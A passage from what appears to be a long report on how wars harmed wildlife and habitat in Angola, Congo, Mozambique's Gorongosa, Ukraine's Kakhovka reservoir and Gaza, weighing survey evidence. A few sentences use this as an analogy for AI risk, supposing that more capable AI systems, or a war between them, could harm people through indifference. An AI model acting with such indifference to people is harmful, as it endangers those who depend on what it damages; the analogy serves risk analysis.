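| Snare | 667 | 552 | 405 |
| Shotgun | 0 | 0 | 96 |

Hunters first used the rifles on large animals in the open savannah, which were too big to hide in patches of bush. Medium-sized animals, such as antelope, could hide there, where rifles were not much use. From 1992, more refugees arrived from eastern Angola and brought wire snares that caught animals in the bushes. By the end of the war, hunters had depleted both large and medium-sized animals. The government then collected most of the rifles, and hunters turned to shotguns, metal traps and motorbikes.

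Rifles matter so much because hunting with guns is about ten times as efficient as hunting with bows, according to earlier research that Braga-Pereira and colleagues cite. By spreading rifles, a war can greatly increase the pressure on wildlife even if there are no more hunters and people care about animals as much as before. Similarly, if AI systems became much more capable, humans could be in more danger even if the systems' attitude to them stayed the same.

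In a companion study, *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa*, 20 of 26 species became scarcer during the war, according to the hunters, while the smallest species held steady. Every informant blamed the spread of automatic rifles and ammunition, but 70% also mentioned the loss of money for anti-poaching patrols, 69% mentioned military bases inside the protected areas, and a quarter mentioned refugee settlements.

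In a statistical model, rifle use, body size and position in the food chain together explained 55% of the variation in how far each species declined. Species that hunters shot more often had declined more, as had larger species and carnivores. These results are suggestive, but the abundance estimates also came from local hunters, who rated each species on a scale from absent to highly abundant. A hunter who remembers shooting a lot of eland may also remember eland as common. Relying on memory is a problem too, because a hunter who was 50 in 2017 was only about eight when the war began.

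Fear of prosecution may also have distorted the answers. Few hunters admitted to killing elephants, and the researchers suspect this is one reason their model showed no link between an animal's size and how often hunters used rifles to hunt it. The order of events is more credible than the exact percentages because it fits what people knew about when the rifles and the refugees arrived.

After the war, most of the large mammals did not recover in the savannah, and hunters moved on to smaller prey. Hunting also became more commercial, as individuals who sell their catch replaced groups that drove animals into nets and shared the meat. Braga-Pereira and colleagues suggest that each of these individuals may now try to take as many animals as a whole group used to.

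### Rangers who stayed at their posts

If lapsed protection is the most common pathway, keeping some protection should reduce the losses, and the Congolese parks offer a rough test of this. In the Okapi Reserve, rangers supported by conservation charities and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, ran patrols from Epulu and two research areas during the worst years of killing. The reserve lost about half its elephants. Maiko National Park had virtually no protection, and its elephant population fell from around 6,000 to between 1,000 and 3,000, according to informed guesses.

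Kahuzi-Biega National Park fared worst. Rebels linked to the Rwandan genocide occupied its lowlands soon after the war began, killed guards and stole equipment, and the park authorities did not regain any of the area until 2007. The lowland forest had about 3,720 elephants before the war, but a partial survey ten years later found no sign of any. In the park's uplands, elephant numbers fell from about 800 to about 20.

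Beyers and colleagues conclude that even limited protection made a difference. They are probably right, but rangers tend to stay where they can survive. The men who drove the guards out of Kahuzi-Biega were unusually violent and might have killed most of the elephants whatever the rangers did. People also set up mines and settlements inside that park, which brought in more people who needed food.

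Comparing areas within the Okapi Reserve avoids some of these problems. Dung density rose noticeably at nine of the survey locations, seven of them in the better-protected zone. But elephants walk away from danger, so some of the animals near Epulu probably came from elsewhere in the reserve. The patrols created a safe place, but it is hard to say how many elephants would have died without it.

*Wildlife and warfare* (Hillman Smith, 2018) follows one park in Congo through eight conflicts, using aerial surveys from 1976 onwards. The park, Garamba, is the former home of the northern white rhino. One of the worst collapses came between 1978 and 1984, when Congo itself was not at war, but the park had no international support and poachers could easily get guns from the war in neighbouring Sudan. Estimates of the elephant population fell from about 22,670 to 3,300, though the later survey took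 place at the end of the wet season, when visibility was poor. During the second Congo war, from 1998 to 2003, donors kept paying salaries and patrols continued. Elephant estimates went from 5,872 to 6,948, which is roughly stable given the margins of error.

This is better evidence than a comparison between parks because the place stays the same, but it is still imperfect. The first collapse happened during a wave of poaching across East and Central Africa, before the ivory ban. By 1998 the surviving elephants lived mainly in the south of the park, near the headquarters, where they were easier to guard. Hillman Smith also worked for the park authorities for much of the period, and so is not a neutral judge of whether the support was worthwhile.

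When rebels disarmed Garamba's rangers in 1997, poachers reached the southern rivers and hippo numbers fell by 78%. Hippos are easy to shoot but hard to retrieve from water full of crocodiles, and far more of them rotted than people ate. The killing started as exploitation, but the waste is closer to indifference. Giraffes were protected by the local Azande people's taboos against killing them. Their numbers were fairly stable until horsemen arrived from northern Sudan who did not share the taboos and wanted giraffe tails for dowries.

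Gaynor and colleagues describe another assessment of Garamba, which found that bushmeat hunting increased with war even though anti-poaching patrols continued throughout. They suggest that addressing food shortages and the meat trade might have helped more there than extra enforcement.

Protection can also endanger people. *Private management of African protected areas improves wildlife and tourism outcomes* raises the possibility that armed groups cut off from a park's resources will turn to robbing civilians. Rangers take the greatest risk. A Virunga National Park official told Mongabay that armed groups had killed nearly 200 of the park's rangers since it opened.

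Where protection worked, much of it depended on other humans guarding the animals, often with money from abroad. The animals had no way to ensure that this help continued.

### Eastern Congo and Sudan since 2023

Fighting has returned to many of the same parks. The M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, took up arms again in 2021 and now controls large parts of eastern Congo. Mongabay's *Poaching intensifies in M23 occupied areas of Virunga National Park* (2025) reports that rangers have had to abandon a series of posts since April 2024. Poaching spread, women and girls sold wild meat door to door, and rebels reportedly offered park land at $30 a hectare to win over residents.

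Park officials say Virunga's wildlife has halved since the M23 returned, but this number is doubtful. One official described it as a loss of half the park's species, while another said no species had disappeared and some animals had moved away for safety. It is also unclear how anyone could have counted the animals. Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Armed Conflict Menaces Gorilla Habitat in Eastern DRC* notes that without patrols in M23-held areas, the effects on mammals are difficult to assess.

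Virunga's mountain gorillas seem to have done better than most of its animals. The park recorded ten births in 2024 and reported that the population was still growing. It credits a network of 110 local people who work with park staff to track and watch over the gorillas. Few other animals in the park get this much attention. Births alone do not prove growth, and poachers' traps still catch gorillas. But the case fits the older evidence that a small number of committed people can protect a bystander during a war.

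Maiko may be another example. It had almost no protection in the previous war, but allAfrica's *The Challenges of Protecting Wildlife From War in Eastern DRC* reports that a few rangers there have shielded gorillas and elephants from the current fighting. The claim comes from the park's assistant director, so an independent survey would help to confirm it.

Armed groups may sometimes drive rangers out deliberately. Emmanuel Bahati Lukoo, assistant manager of Kahuzi-Biega, says in allAfrica's *Protecting the Congo's Forests Means Protecting People's Lives* (2026) that some politicians get armed groups to raid rangers' posts to keep the rangers from working. He also says the groups camp in protected areas and use local young people, sometimes by force, to dig minerals and make charcoal. If he is right, the attackers have nothing against the animals but want the rangers gone because they block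 access to something valuable.

Rebels attacked the Okapi Reserve again on the night of 30 September 2026, killing a ranger and burning down a substation in the north-east, according to Radio Okapi's *Un écogarde tué et une sous-station de la Réserve de faune* (2026). The attack was attributed to the Allied Democratic Forces, an armed group active in eastern Congo.

Sudan's civil war has driven displaced people and livestock into and around Dinder National Park, in the south-east of the country. The Planetary Security Initiative's *Conflict, Climate and Gender Assessment in and around the Dinder National Park* (2026) describes growing competition for land and water, including disputes between herders and park rangers over livestock in protected areas. Sudan Tribune (2026) reports that armed herders killed seven police officers on a routine patrol inside the park, where illegal grazing, mining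 and poaching had been increasing for years. These pressures closely match the pathways that Gaynor and colleagues found in older wars, but neither report gives the number of animals left in Dinder.

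## Gorongosa National Park before, during and after civil war

Gorongosa National Park, in central Mozambique, is one of the few parks in these case studies with good animal counts from both before and after a war. The ecologist Ken Tinley counted its large animals from the air six times between 1968 and 1972, and other researchers resumed the counts in 1994. In between, a civil war from 1977 to 1992 killed hundreds of thousands of people, and much of the fighting took place in and around the park.

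*War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park* (Stalmans, Massad and colleagues, 2019) combines 15 surveys to measure how far animal numbers fell and how well they recovered. Survey methods changed over the years, so the paper uses only sightings from the same 1,700 square kilometres of valley floor.

### A loss of about 14% a year

Before the war, the nine species that Tinley counted had a combined weight of about 9,300 kilograms per square kilometre, similar to the Serengeti's. By the mid-1990s, that weight had fallen by 96%. Militias based in the park hunted mainly for meat, and ivory helped to pay for the war. People kept hunting for some time after the war ended because they were hungry, according to *An Alternate Savanna* (Fernandez, 2020).

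The table covers four of the species. The 1972 counts come from *Anthropogenically driven spatial niche partitioning in a large herbivore assemblage*, and the losses come from Stalmans and colleagues. The latest counts come from Stalmans and Peel's *Aerial wildlife count of the Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique, November 2020* (2020), the news site Club of Mozambique, and Travel Africa's *Gorongosa*.

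| Species | Count in 1972 | Loss by the 1990s | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo | about 6,000 | more than 99% | 1,958 (2024) |
| Waterbuck | about 3,000 | 90–99% | more than 65,000 (2024) |
| Zebra | about 2,000 | 93–97% | 41 (2022) |
| Sable antelope | about 100 | 90–99% | 553 (2020) |

Elephants and hippos also declined by 93–97%, and wildebeest by more than 99%. The 2024 survey found 873 elephants, the most since the war. Club of Mozambique reports that observers counted about 900 hippos and 1,500 wildebeest in 2022.

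The figures for the low point are rough. The 1994 survey covered only about 4% of the valley floor, so it could easily miss a whole herd. No survey recorded any buffalo until 2001, although people on other flights had seen a few. In 2000, observers happened to fly over most of the park's elephants, so their estimate was improbably high, and in 2002 they found none.

A 90% loss over the 15 years of the war is a decline of about 14% a year (a yearly growth rate of λ = 0.1^(1/15) ≈ 0.86). For comparison, the Okapi Reserve's elephants declined by about 6% a year between the two surveys there. Hunters in Gorongosa must have killed more than 14% of the animals each year, because the survivors kept breeding. If a herd would otherwise have grown by 10% a year, hunters would have had to kill about 22% of it each year.

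The 15-year figure is partly an assumption, since nobody surveyed the park between 1972 and 1994. The carcasses observers saw in 1994 were old, which suggests that most of the buffalo, elephants and hippos had died before 1990. A 90% loss between 1977 and 1990 would mean a decline of about 16% a year. The same loss spread over the 22 years between surveys would mean a decline of about 10% a year.

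### Effects on predators and plants

The large herbivores all survived in small numbers, but several of the top carnivores did not. Daskin and Pringle blame the loss of prey, hunters who kill carnivores for their skins, and snares set for other animals. Gorongosa had about 200 lions before the war and only a handful afterwards, according to *The Primates of Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique*. Hyenas, leopards and wild dogs almost disappeared. The first confirmed leopard sighting after the war was in March 2018, more than 25 years after it ended.

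The loss of the herbivores also changed the vegetation, although the direction of the change was not obvious in advance. With fewer browsers to eat young trees, more trees should grow up. But grazers eat grass, and losing them leaves more of it to dry out and burn, so fires should kill more young trees.

In Gorongosa, the first effect was stronger. *Ecological legacies of civil war* (Daskin, Stalmans and Pringle, 2016) reports 35 years of woodland expansion after herbivore populations collapsed. Trees spread most where wildlife had been most abundant before the war, as we would expect if the loss of animals were the cause. The study could not rule out that rising carbon dioxide, which makes trees grow faster, also contributed. But carbon dioxide rose everywhere in the park, so it would not easily explain why trees spread most where the herds had been.

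An invasive shrub, *Mimosa pigra*, also spread while the herbivores were scarce, but Daskin and Pringle report that it is back to its pre-war level. *Trophic rewilding revives biotic resistance to shrub invasion*, a 2020 study led by the ecologist Jennifer Guyton, attributes the decline to the herbivores' recovery. The trees may take longer to respond, because full-grown trees are out of reach of most antelopes.

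War therefore affected species that nobody was hunting. A plant that needs open grassland could lose its habitat because militias a few kilometres away were eating buffalo. The survey of 144 case studies described earlier probably misses many effects like this, since finding them requires studying the whole food web for decades.

### Elephants without tusks

Some female elephants never grow tusks, and ivory poachers have little reason to shoot them. Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues (2021) found that the share of Gorongosa's female elephants without tusks rose from 18.5% before the war to 50.9% afterwards.

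The selection must have been strong. Of 1,000 females before the war, 185 would have had no tusks and 815 would have had them. If 90% died and none were born, the 100 survivors would include 51 without tusks and 49 with them. About 28% of the tuskless females would then have survived, compared with 6% of the tusked ones. On these assumptions, having no tusks made a female more than four times as likely to survive the war.

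Tuskless male elephants are almost never seen. The family patterns fit a mutation on the X chromosome that makes females tuskless and kills males before birth. A female with the mutation on one X chromosome still has a working copy of the gene on the other, but a male has only one X chromosome.

On average, four pregnancies of a tuskless mother would produce:

- a daughter without tusks
- a daughter with tusks
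- a son with tusks
- a son who inherits the mutation and dies before birth.

Two thirds of a tuskless mother's living calves should therefore be female, and PBS's *Extreme ivory poaching led to tuskless elephants in Mozambique* reports that almost 66% were. Popular Science's *Ivory poaching has triggered a surge in elephants born without tusks* reports that about half of the daughters were tuskless, which the explanation also predicts.

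The researchers then compared the genomes of 18 elephants with and without tusks and identified two likely genes, AMELX and MEP1a, both involved in tooth development. In humans, damage to AMELX and neighbouring genes can cause a syndrome that is fatal to males and stunts the human equivalent of tusks, the upper incisors next to the front teeth. This closely resembles tusklessness in elephants, but the exact mutation in elephants is still uncertain.

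Tusklessness helped individual elephants during the war, but it is a disadvantage in peacetime. A tuskless mother loses about one pregnancy in four, which slows the population's recovery. Tusklessness may also affect the trees, because elephants use their tusks to strip bark. A preliminary analysis of dung suggests that tuskless females eat mostly grass, while those with tusks eat more woody plants.

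Tusklessness should become rarer if poaching stays low. Only half of a tuskless mother's daughters inherit the trait, so in a simple model the tuskless share of females halves with every generation, from 51% among the survivors to about 25% among their daughters. The observed rate in the first decade after the war was closer to a third, almost twice the pre-war rate. A second gene or chance in a small population might explain the difference. Africa Geographic reports that the researchers expect the effect to fade if the park continues to recover. But elephant generations last more than 20 years, so the effect of a war that ended in 1992 will probably still be visible in the herd in the second half of this century.

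### Which species came back

By 2018, the combined weight of the nine species had recovered to about 95% of its pre-war level. But waterbuck, a type of antelope, made up nearly three quarters of that weight, up from about 4% before the war. The share made up by elephants, hippos and buffalo had fallen from 89% to 23%.

Even the 95% is probably a little too high. Tinley counted animals from a plane across wide strips of land, whereas later teams used helicopters and narrower strips, which miss fewer animals. A similar method missed an estimated 40% of waterbuck in South Africa's Kruger National Park. If Tinley missed that many, Gorongosa had around 5,000 waterbuck before the war instead of 3,000. That is still a small fraction of today's number, but such undercounts would make the wartime loss look smaller than it was and the recovery more complete.

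Most of the increase came from animals that had survived in the park. The nine most numerous species in 2018, including waterbuck, impala and warthog, made up 98% of the herbivores counted, and nobody had brought any of them into the park. They are also unlikely to have wandered in from outside, because observers who flew 337 kilometres of survey lines north of the park in 2000 saw one sable antelope and none of the other large species.

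Other species needed help, so between 2007 and 2018 the park brought in 465 herbivores of seven species, mainly 210 buffalo and 180 wildebeest. Rhino Africa's *Impact in Gorongosa* (2026) also mentions 32 newly arrived zebra. The park began bringing in predators in 2018, starting with 14 wild dogs. Park staff released six leopards from 2020 to 2024 and 15 hyenas from 2022 to 2024, according to Gorongosa National Park (2025). Lions recovered from the few that were left.

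Recovery has been uneven partly because species that lost a larger share of their population need longer to recover, even at the same growth rate. A population that grows by 10% a year needs about 24 years to make up a 90% loss and about 48 years to make up a 99% loss. Buffalo have grown at about that rate, from 670 in 2014 to 1,212 in 2020 in the area that researchers surveyed every time. If they continue at 10% a year from the 1,958 counted in 2024, they will reach their pre-war number around 2036, nearly 60 years after the war began.

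Waterbuck may also have started with more survivors, because they can live all year on the floodplain, which people cannot reach for much of the year. Anyone approaching is visible from far away, and there are few trees on which to set a snare. However, the 1994 survey did not find unusually many waterbuck, and Stalmans and colleagues say they cannot explain the species' success.

A shortage of predators probably helped too. In 2016, Gorongosa had less than 30% of the lions its prey could have supported. Small and medium-sized antelopes, whose numbers predators usually limit, benefited most.

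By 2020, the number of waterbuck had fallen by about 12% in two years, after Cyclone Idai hit in March 2019. The park's main lake grew to ten times its dry-season size, parts of the floodplain stayed underwater for nearly seven months, and the grass died. Stalmans and Peel estimated that there were 3,300 waterbuck carcasses from that year, compared with an expected 700 to 2,700 natural deaths. They suggested that the long flood had increased competition for food and that the larger grazers might start to replace waterbuck, as happened in a Kenyan park. This had not happened by 2024, when the count of more than 65,000 waterbuck was the highest so far.

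The 2024 survey recorded 110,513 large animals, including 2,748 crocodiles. Club of Mozambique repeats the park's statement that there are more herbivores now than in the 1960s and 1970s. That may well be true, but the two totals cannot be compared directly because Tinley did not count impala, warthog and other smaller species. Executive Digest's *Parque moçambicano da Gorongosa prepara nova contagem aérea de fauna em outubro* (2026) reported plans for another survey in October 2026.

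### Money and protection after the war

The recovery sped up after 2004, when the Carr Foundation, a charity set up by the American philanthropist Greg Carr, began helping the government run the park. The two signed an agreement in 2008 that now runs until 2043. The foundation helped pay for rangers, new buildings and research, as well as schools, health care and farming projects for people living nearby. Other donors also contributed, including the American aid agency USAID, which helped fund the 2020 count. The park now has about 1,700 workers, some of them seasonal.

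Protecting the animals was a large task even in peacetime. In 2015 and 2016, rangers confiscated 12,363 snares and 317 steel traps. After the park retrained its rangers, the number of snares and traps fell by an estimated 49% in a year. In 2024, the survey team saw no signs of poaching.

It is hard to tell how much of the recovery was due to this work. Peace came first, and antelopes with few predators and plenty of grass would have multiplied anyway if people had left them alone. There was also no similar park nearby that went without the money and could serve as a comparison. The project paid for the surveys after 2002 and employed some of the researchers, so the people who judged the recovery had an interest in its success. That is no reason to doubt the counts, which involved an outside expert and are published in detail.

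Elsewhere, peace alone has often not been enough for wildlife to recover. Around Quiçama in Angola, mammals declined by 77% during the war, and only some small species recovered afterwards, according to *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa*. In south-east Angola, surveyors found about 1,800 elephants in 2005, three years after the war ended, and the population was growing. *Poaching and human encroachment reverse recovery of African savannah elephants* reports that the population later declined, despite 14 years of peace.

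Mozambique had a similar setback. Its elephant population fell from more than 20,000 in 2008 to about 10,800 in 2014, according to Green Savers' *População de elefantes em Moçambique mais do que duplica desde 2018* (2026). The decline began 16 years after the civil war ended, and at nearly 10% a year it was not much slower than Gorongosa's loss of animals during the war. Gorongosa's elephants were recovering over the same period.

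The national total has since risen again. RTP's *Número de elefantes em Moçambique mais que duplica* (2026) reports 22,718 elephants in the 2025 census, more than twice as many as in 2018. Doubling in seven years requires growth of about 10% a year, but breeding seldom increases an elephant population by more than about 7% a year. Some of the increase therefore probably comes from better counting or from elephants arriving from neighbouring countries.

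Akagera National Park in Rwanda, which also lost much of its wildlife to war and its aftermath, has recovered much as Gorongosa has. It once had about 300 lions, but poaching and conflict with people had eliminated them by 2001, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The park brought in seven lions in 2015 and two more in 2017, and now has at least 70. Buffalo increased from 882 in 2010 to about 3,300. Rhinos, last seen in 2007, began returning in 2017.

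Akagera relies on much closer management than Gorongosa. It has an electric fence, and teams locate every rhino and track the lions each day. The lions have multiplied so quickly that staff now use fertility control to slow their breeding. Gorongosa is unfenced, and most of its animals descend from survivors. Yet both parks had to import species that war or its aftermath had wiped out there, and both needed years of paid protection.

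Commercial hunting, like philanthropy, can fund wildlife restoration, because hunters who pay to shoot a few buffalo benefit when buffalo are plentiful. Mongabay's *Mozambique safari operator wins conservation award at COP17* (2026) reports that a company that runs hunting safaris in Mozambique's Zambezi Delta won an international conservation award in October 2026 for helping to restore wildlife.

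Gorongosa is good evidence that a community of large mammals can lose more than 90% of its numbers and regain most of its total weight within about 25 years, but poor evidence that this usually happens. Researchers have studied the park thoroughly partly because it had money for helicopters and a research centre, and the same funding also paid to protect the animals. Parks without a donor are less likely to recover and less likely to have their animals counted. Most species in Gorongosa also had survivors, and the rest could be replaced from populations elsewhere. Whether humans could recover in the same way would depend heavily on these conditions.

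## Measurements of habitat destroyed in war, and the law that followed

Gorongosa's surviving antelopes could multiply because the war had left their grass and water intact. War can also destroy habitat. Daskin and Pringle think this is the more likely way for war to harm species that people seldom hunt, including most birds, reptiles, amphibians and invertebrates. A war between AI systems could pose a similar danger to people, who depend on farmland and water supplies that machines could ruin without targeting anyone.

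### Measuring habitat from orbit and on the ground

Woods and Chan note in *Behind the Pixels* (2026) that the forests under most pressure from war are often the most dangerous to monitor on the ground, so most measurements of wartime habitat loss start with satellites. Images from the American Landsat satellites show the ground in squares 30 metres across, and those from the European Sentinel-2 satellites in squares of 10 metres. In 2020, Norway paid for the public release of images of tropical forest with 5-metre detail, according to CEOBS, a British charity that monitors the environmental effects of war.

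Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Researchers compare the two with the Normalised Difference Vegetation Index (NDVI):

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

If a willow thicket reflects 40% of the near-infrared light and 6% of the red, its NDVI is (0.40 − 0.06) / (0.40 + 0.06), or about 0.74. Sand that reflects 27% of the near-infrared and 23% of the red has an NDVI of (0.27 − 0.23) / (0.27 + 0.23), or 0.08. In *Initial stages of revegetation at the bottom of the drained Kakhovka Reservoir*, Kuzemko, Prylutskyi and colleagues (2025) found matching averages for dense vegetation and for bare shell and sand.

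Researchers cannot identify plants from an index alone, so they also need field visits. Kuzemko and colleagues visited the drained reservoir in southern Ukraine three times and outlined patches of willow, marsh, mud and sand on a map. They used 70% of this data to train a computer program to recognise each habitat in Sentinel-2 images, and the rest to test it. The program was right 99% of the time in the test. The map as a whole is probably less accurate, because few of the patches lie near the eastern bank, which Russian troops hold.

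Satellite images also don't show most animals, so a forest can look much the same from above after poachers have killed half its elephants.

### Forest loss in the tropics

Landholm, Pradhan and Kropp (2019), in *Diverging forest land use dynamics induced by armed conflict across the tropics*, compared forest loss around fighting with average rates between 1992 and 2015. Conflict areas across the tropics were four times as likely as average to lose forest in the following years, and those in Colombia were eight times as likely. Daskin and Pringle describe the tropical result as a rate of loss two to four times higher than in peaceful places.

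They also point out that the study did not control for population density or ease of access, both of which could matter a great deal. Suppose loggers clear 3 square kilometres a year in a district with a road and 1 square kilometre a year in a district without a road, in war and peace alike. If most of the fighting happens near the road, a simple comparison will show far more forest loss where there is war, even though the war had no effect on logging.

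*Towards Causal Inference for Spatio-Temporal Data* shows how much such controls can change the result for Colombia. It divides the country into squares of 10 by 10 kilometres and follows each from 2000 to 2018. Squares with conflict in a given year lost, on average, almost 50% more forest that year than squares without. Adjusting for distance to the nearest road shrank the gap by a third, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

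The study then compared each square only with itself over time, as the research on elephant carcasses did with its sites. In this comparison, forest loss was slightly lower in conflict years, but chance could easily explain the difference. Separate tests for each of Colombia's departments found two where conflict seemed to increase forest loss and two where it seemed to reduce it. With about 30 departments, one or two such results would be expected by chance.

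This undermines the eightfold figure for Colombia, and the fourfold figure for the tropics comes from the same kind of comparison. War may still harm forests in ways the stricter method misses, for example if families flee the fighting and clear land 30 kilometres away. The effect probably also varies by country. *The impacts of warfare and armed conflict on land systems*, a literature review, concludes that war can greatly change land use, but not always in the same direction. Pacific Standard's *How the End of Civil Conflicts Can Lead to Increased Deforestation* describes four countries where forest loss rose after peace.

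### Displaced people in Congo's forests

*Impacts of civil conflict on primary forest habitat* (Nackoney, Molinario and colleagues, 2014) examines how war can lead to forest clearing in northern Congo. It uses Landsat images of the forests in and around the Luo Scientific Reserve, where biologists have studied bonobos since 1973. The yearly rate of primary forest loss there was more than twice as high between 1990 and 2000 as between 2000 and 2010.

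The pattern of clearing suggests that people fleeing the fighting were responsible. During the war, small, scattered clearings became more common deep in the forest, as we would expect if people were hiding there and planting food. Ground reports also described people fleeing into the interior. After the wars, people cleared more land near their old villages instead, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Congo's Civil Wars Took A Toll On Its Forests*.

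The two decades don't match the dates of the wars, however. Congo's two civil wars ran from 1996 to 2003, so the first decade includes about six years before the wars and the second includes about three years of war. Images from 1995 would have helped to separate wartime clearing from peacetime clearing, but clouds made them unusable. If war caused the extra clearing, the wartime rate was presumably even higher than the 1990s average.

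Smithsonian magazine reports that the forest usually lost less than 1% of its area between one set of images and the next. Over roughly the same period, from 1991 to 2005, the number of bonobos fell from nearly 250 to about 100. Hunting is a much better explanation for this decline than the loss of so few trees, which could hardly have killed so many bonobos. The clearings mainly show where people went.

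Official refugee camps have also used a modest amount of wood relative to the size of Africa's forests. Glew and Hudson estimate from a model that supporting registered refugees in sub-Saharan Africa took about 35,000 hectares of timber between 1990 and 2005. That is 350 square kilometres, less than 3% of the area of the Okapi Reserve, although cutting on that scale could devastate a small forest next to a large camp. The estimate excludes people who fled without crossing a border or registering.

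### Herbicides in Vietnam and oil in the Persian Gulf

Displaced families clear forest to feed themselves, and armies sometimes destroy habitat as a way of fighting. The military destruction is the clearest case of indifferent harm, because armies destroy the habitat on purpose and accept the deaths of the animals, which gain them nothing.

Between 1961 and 1971, the US military sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide over South Vietnam, mainly to strip leaves from forests that hid enemy fighters and to destroy crops. The spray fell on roughly 2.6 million hectares, about 15% of the country, and on many places more than once.

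Mangroves suffered most because a single spraying of herbicide usually killed them. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that spraying had affected about 36% of South Vietnam's mangroves and warned that natural regrowth could take more than a century. People later replanted large areas, so the mangroves returned sooner than they would have naturally. Inland forests often survived one spraying, but repeated spraying killed many of the trees, and grass and bamboo took over.

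The best-known evidence on animals is a comparison biologists made after the war. They found 24 species of birds and 5 of mammals in a sprayed area, while two unsprayed forests had 145 and 170 species of birds and 30 and 55 of mammals. The comparison covers only three places, and nobody had counted the animals there before the spraying. Bombing, farming and hunting may also have contributed to the difference.

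The other famous case is from the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraqi forces released oil from Kuwaiti terminals and tankers into the sea, possibly to obstruct an American landing. Some of the spilled oil also came from ships and facilities that the American-led coalition had bombed. Estimates of the spill usually range from 6 to 8 million barrels, or around a billion litres. The oil coated about 700 kilometres of the Saudi coast and killed some 30,000 seabirds. More than a decade later, surveyors still found millions of cubic metres of oily sediment there, much of it in salt marshes.

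Iraqi troops also blew up more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, which Daskin and Pringle describe as retribution for American attacks. If they are right, the damage itself was part of the aim, so indifference explains less of this case than it does of the spraying of Vietnam. The retribution was still directed at Kuwait and its allies, not at the cormorants living nearby.

### The Kakhovka dam

Much more detailed measurements exist for the destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam on 6 June 2023. Russia and Ukraine blame each other for it. Russia controlled the dam at the time and had the means, motive and opportunity to blow it up, according to *The environmental health impacts of Russia's war on Ukraine*.

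Shumilova, Sukhodolov and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental effects of the Kakhovka Dam destruction by warfare in Ukraine*, combined field samples, satellite images and a computer model of the flood. They estimate that 16.4 cubic kilometres of water poured out over two weeks. The flow peaked at about 29,000 cubic metres a second, more than 14 times the usual maximum for the lower river. The flood killed 84 people on the stretch they modelled.

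Nobody could count the drowned mice and voles, so the researchers estimated their losses in three steps:

1. They calculated the depth and speed of the water in squares of 16 by 16 metres.
2. They worked out where the current would have been too dangerous for a swimming rodent.
3. They divided that dangerous area by the whole flooded area.

The floodplain lost an estimated 20–30% of its rodents. This assumes that rodents were spread evenly across it and that those in calmer water survived. Many survivors may have starved later because sediment buried the grass, so the true loss could easily be higher.

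The reservoir's own wildlife did worse. Water drained from 1,944 square kilometres of the reservoir bed, and Shumilova and colleagues infer from this area that about 80% of the living matter was lost. Before the breach, the reservoir held an estimated 6,000–10,000 tonnes of fish and 200,000–500,000 tonnes of mussels and other invertebrates. Some fish, unlike the mussels, could have escaped down the river. Downstream, the flood came just after the spawning season and probably killed all of that year's young fish.

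The harm also reached the Black Sea, where a layer of fresh water 10 metres thick spread across 7,300 square kilometres. At Odesa, the salt content fell from 11 grams per litre to 4.2, and mussels declined by up to half in some places.

Shumilova and colleagues consider pollution the most neglected danger. The exposed mud contains about 83,000 tonnes of lead, cadmium and nickel from decades of industry upstream. Less than 1% escaped as the reservoir drained, but rain and spring floods can wash more into the river, and many households use river water because the mains supply is short. Farmers have also lost the reservoir's water, which used to irrigate 500,000 hectares. *Earth Surface Immune System for Rapid Monitoring of Unknown Anomalies* (2026) monitors the river's delta using Sentinel-2 images from the summers of 2022, 2024 and 2025, and reports that farmers have left a large amount of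 land uncultivated.

### A forest on the reservoir bed

Willows covered much of the drained bed within months, though some observers had expected it to turn into a desert. It helped that the willows were shedding their seeds in early June, when the bed was exposed. Kuzemko and colleagues found 10 plant species at the end of June 2023, 68 by October and 147 by the following May, although the May count came from different sites. The average willow grew from half a centimetre in June to 190 centimetres in October. By then, dense vegetation covered about 950 square kilometres, or 44% of the mapped area.

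Shumilova and colleagues predict that the reservoir bed will recover to 80% of the condition of an undammed river valley within five years. This may prove right for plants, but it rests on a single year of growth. In *The Future of the Kakhovka Reservoir After Ecocide*, Tutova, Lisovets and colleagues (2025) studied 158 plots in April 2025 and argue that woodland dominated by two kinds of tree cannot make up for the diversity of life that the reservoir lost.

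Conditions also vary from place to place. Lisovets, Podorozhniy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 135 plots on Khortytsia, a large island at the upper end of the former reservoir, and found weeds and dry-ground plants spreading across newly exposed sand (*Hemeroby reveals the dynamics of vegetation cover following the destruction of the Kakhovka Reservoir*). *Key features of applying unsupervised classification for monitoring spatiotemporal dynamics of landscape cover* reports that the island's system of floodplain ponds has effectively collapsed. The remaining ponds overheat and dry out in summer. But EPL, a Ukrainian environmental law charity, reports that new wetlands have begun to form on a drained stretch of riverbed beside the island, and that biodiversity there is higher than in 2023.

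Animals have started to arrive in the new forest. UAnimals' *A Forest Found Nowhere Else in Ukraine* describes a May 2026 expedition that found tracks of foxes, jackals and polecats and heard hundreds of nightingales. UAnimals is a campaign group, and the team could safely survey animals only within about 200 metres of the shore. Its account is good evidence that these species are present but weak evidence of how many there are.

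Whether the breach was bad for wildlife in the long run is therefore hard to judge. The reservoir was artificial, and filling it in the 1950s drowned a large floodplain. DW reports that Ukraine's state energy company plans to rebuild the dam, which would drown the new forest. Whatever the long-run effect, a gain for nightingales does not help the fish that died. People in a comparable position would care whether they survived, and would take little comfort from something else flourishing later in their place.

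### Trees and farmland in Gaza

Most of the published measurements from Gaza concern food crops. To assess tree crops, FAO, the UN's food agency, placed 500 random sample points across the plantations that existed in the winter of 2023. It estimated that 90.3% of olive orchards were damaged as of 28 September 2025. If 90% of 500 random points are damaged, the margin of error from sampling is about 2.6 percentage points either way. FAO (2025) also found damage to 13,080 hectares of cropland, or 86.9% of the total.

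TRT World reports higher figures from a satellite analysis by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, which found that Gaza had lost 97% of its tree cover, 95% of its shrubland and 89% of its pasture by May 2025. Trees could not have regrown between May and September, so UNEP and FAO must have measured different things, perhaps because they used different maps of where the trees had been. Both found that the great majority of trees were damaged or gone. Shrubland and pasture matter more to wild animals than orchards do, but none of these figures measures what happened to the animals.

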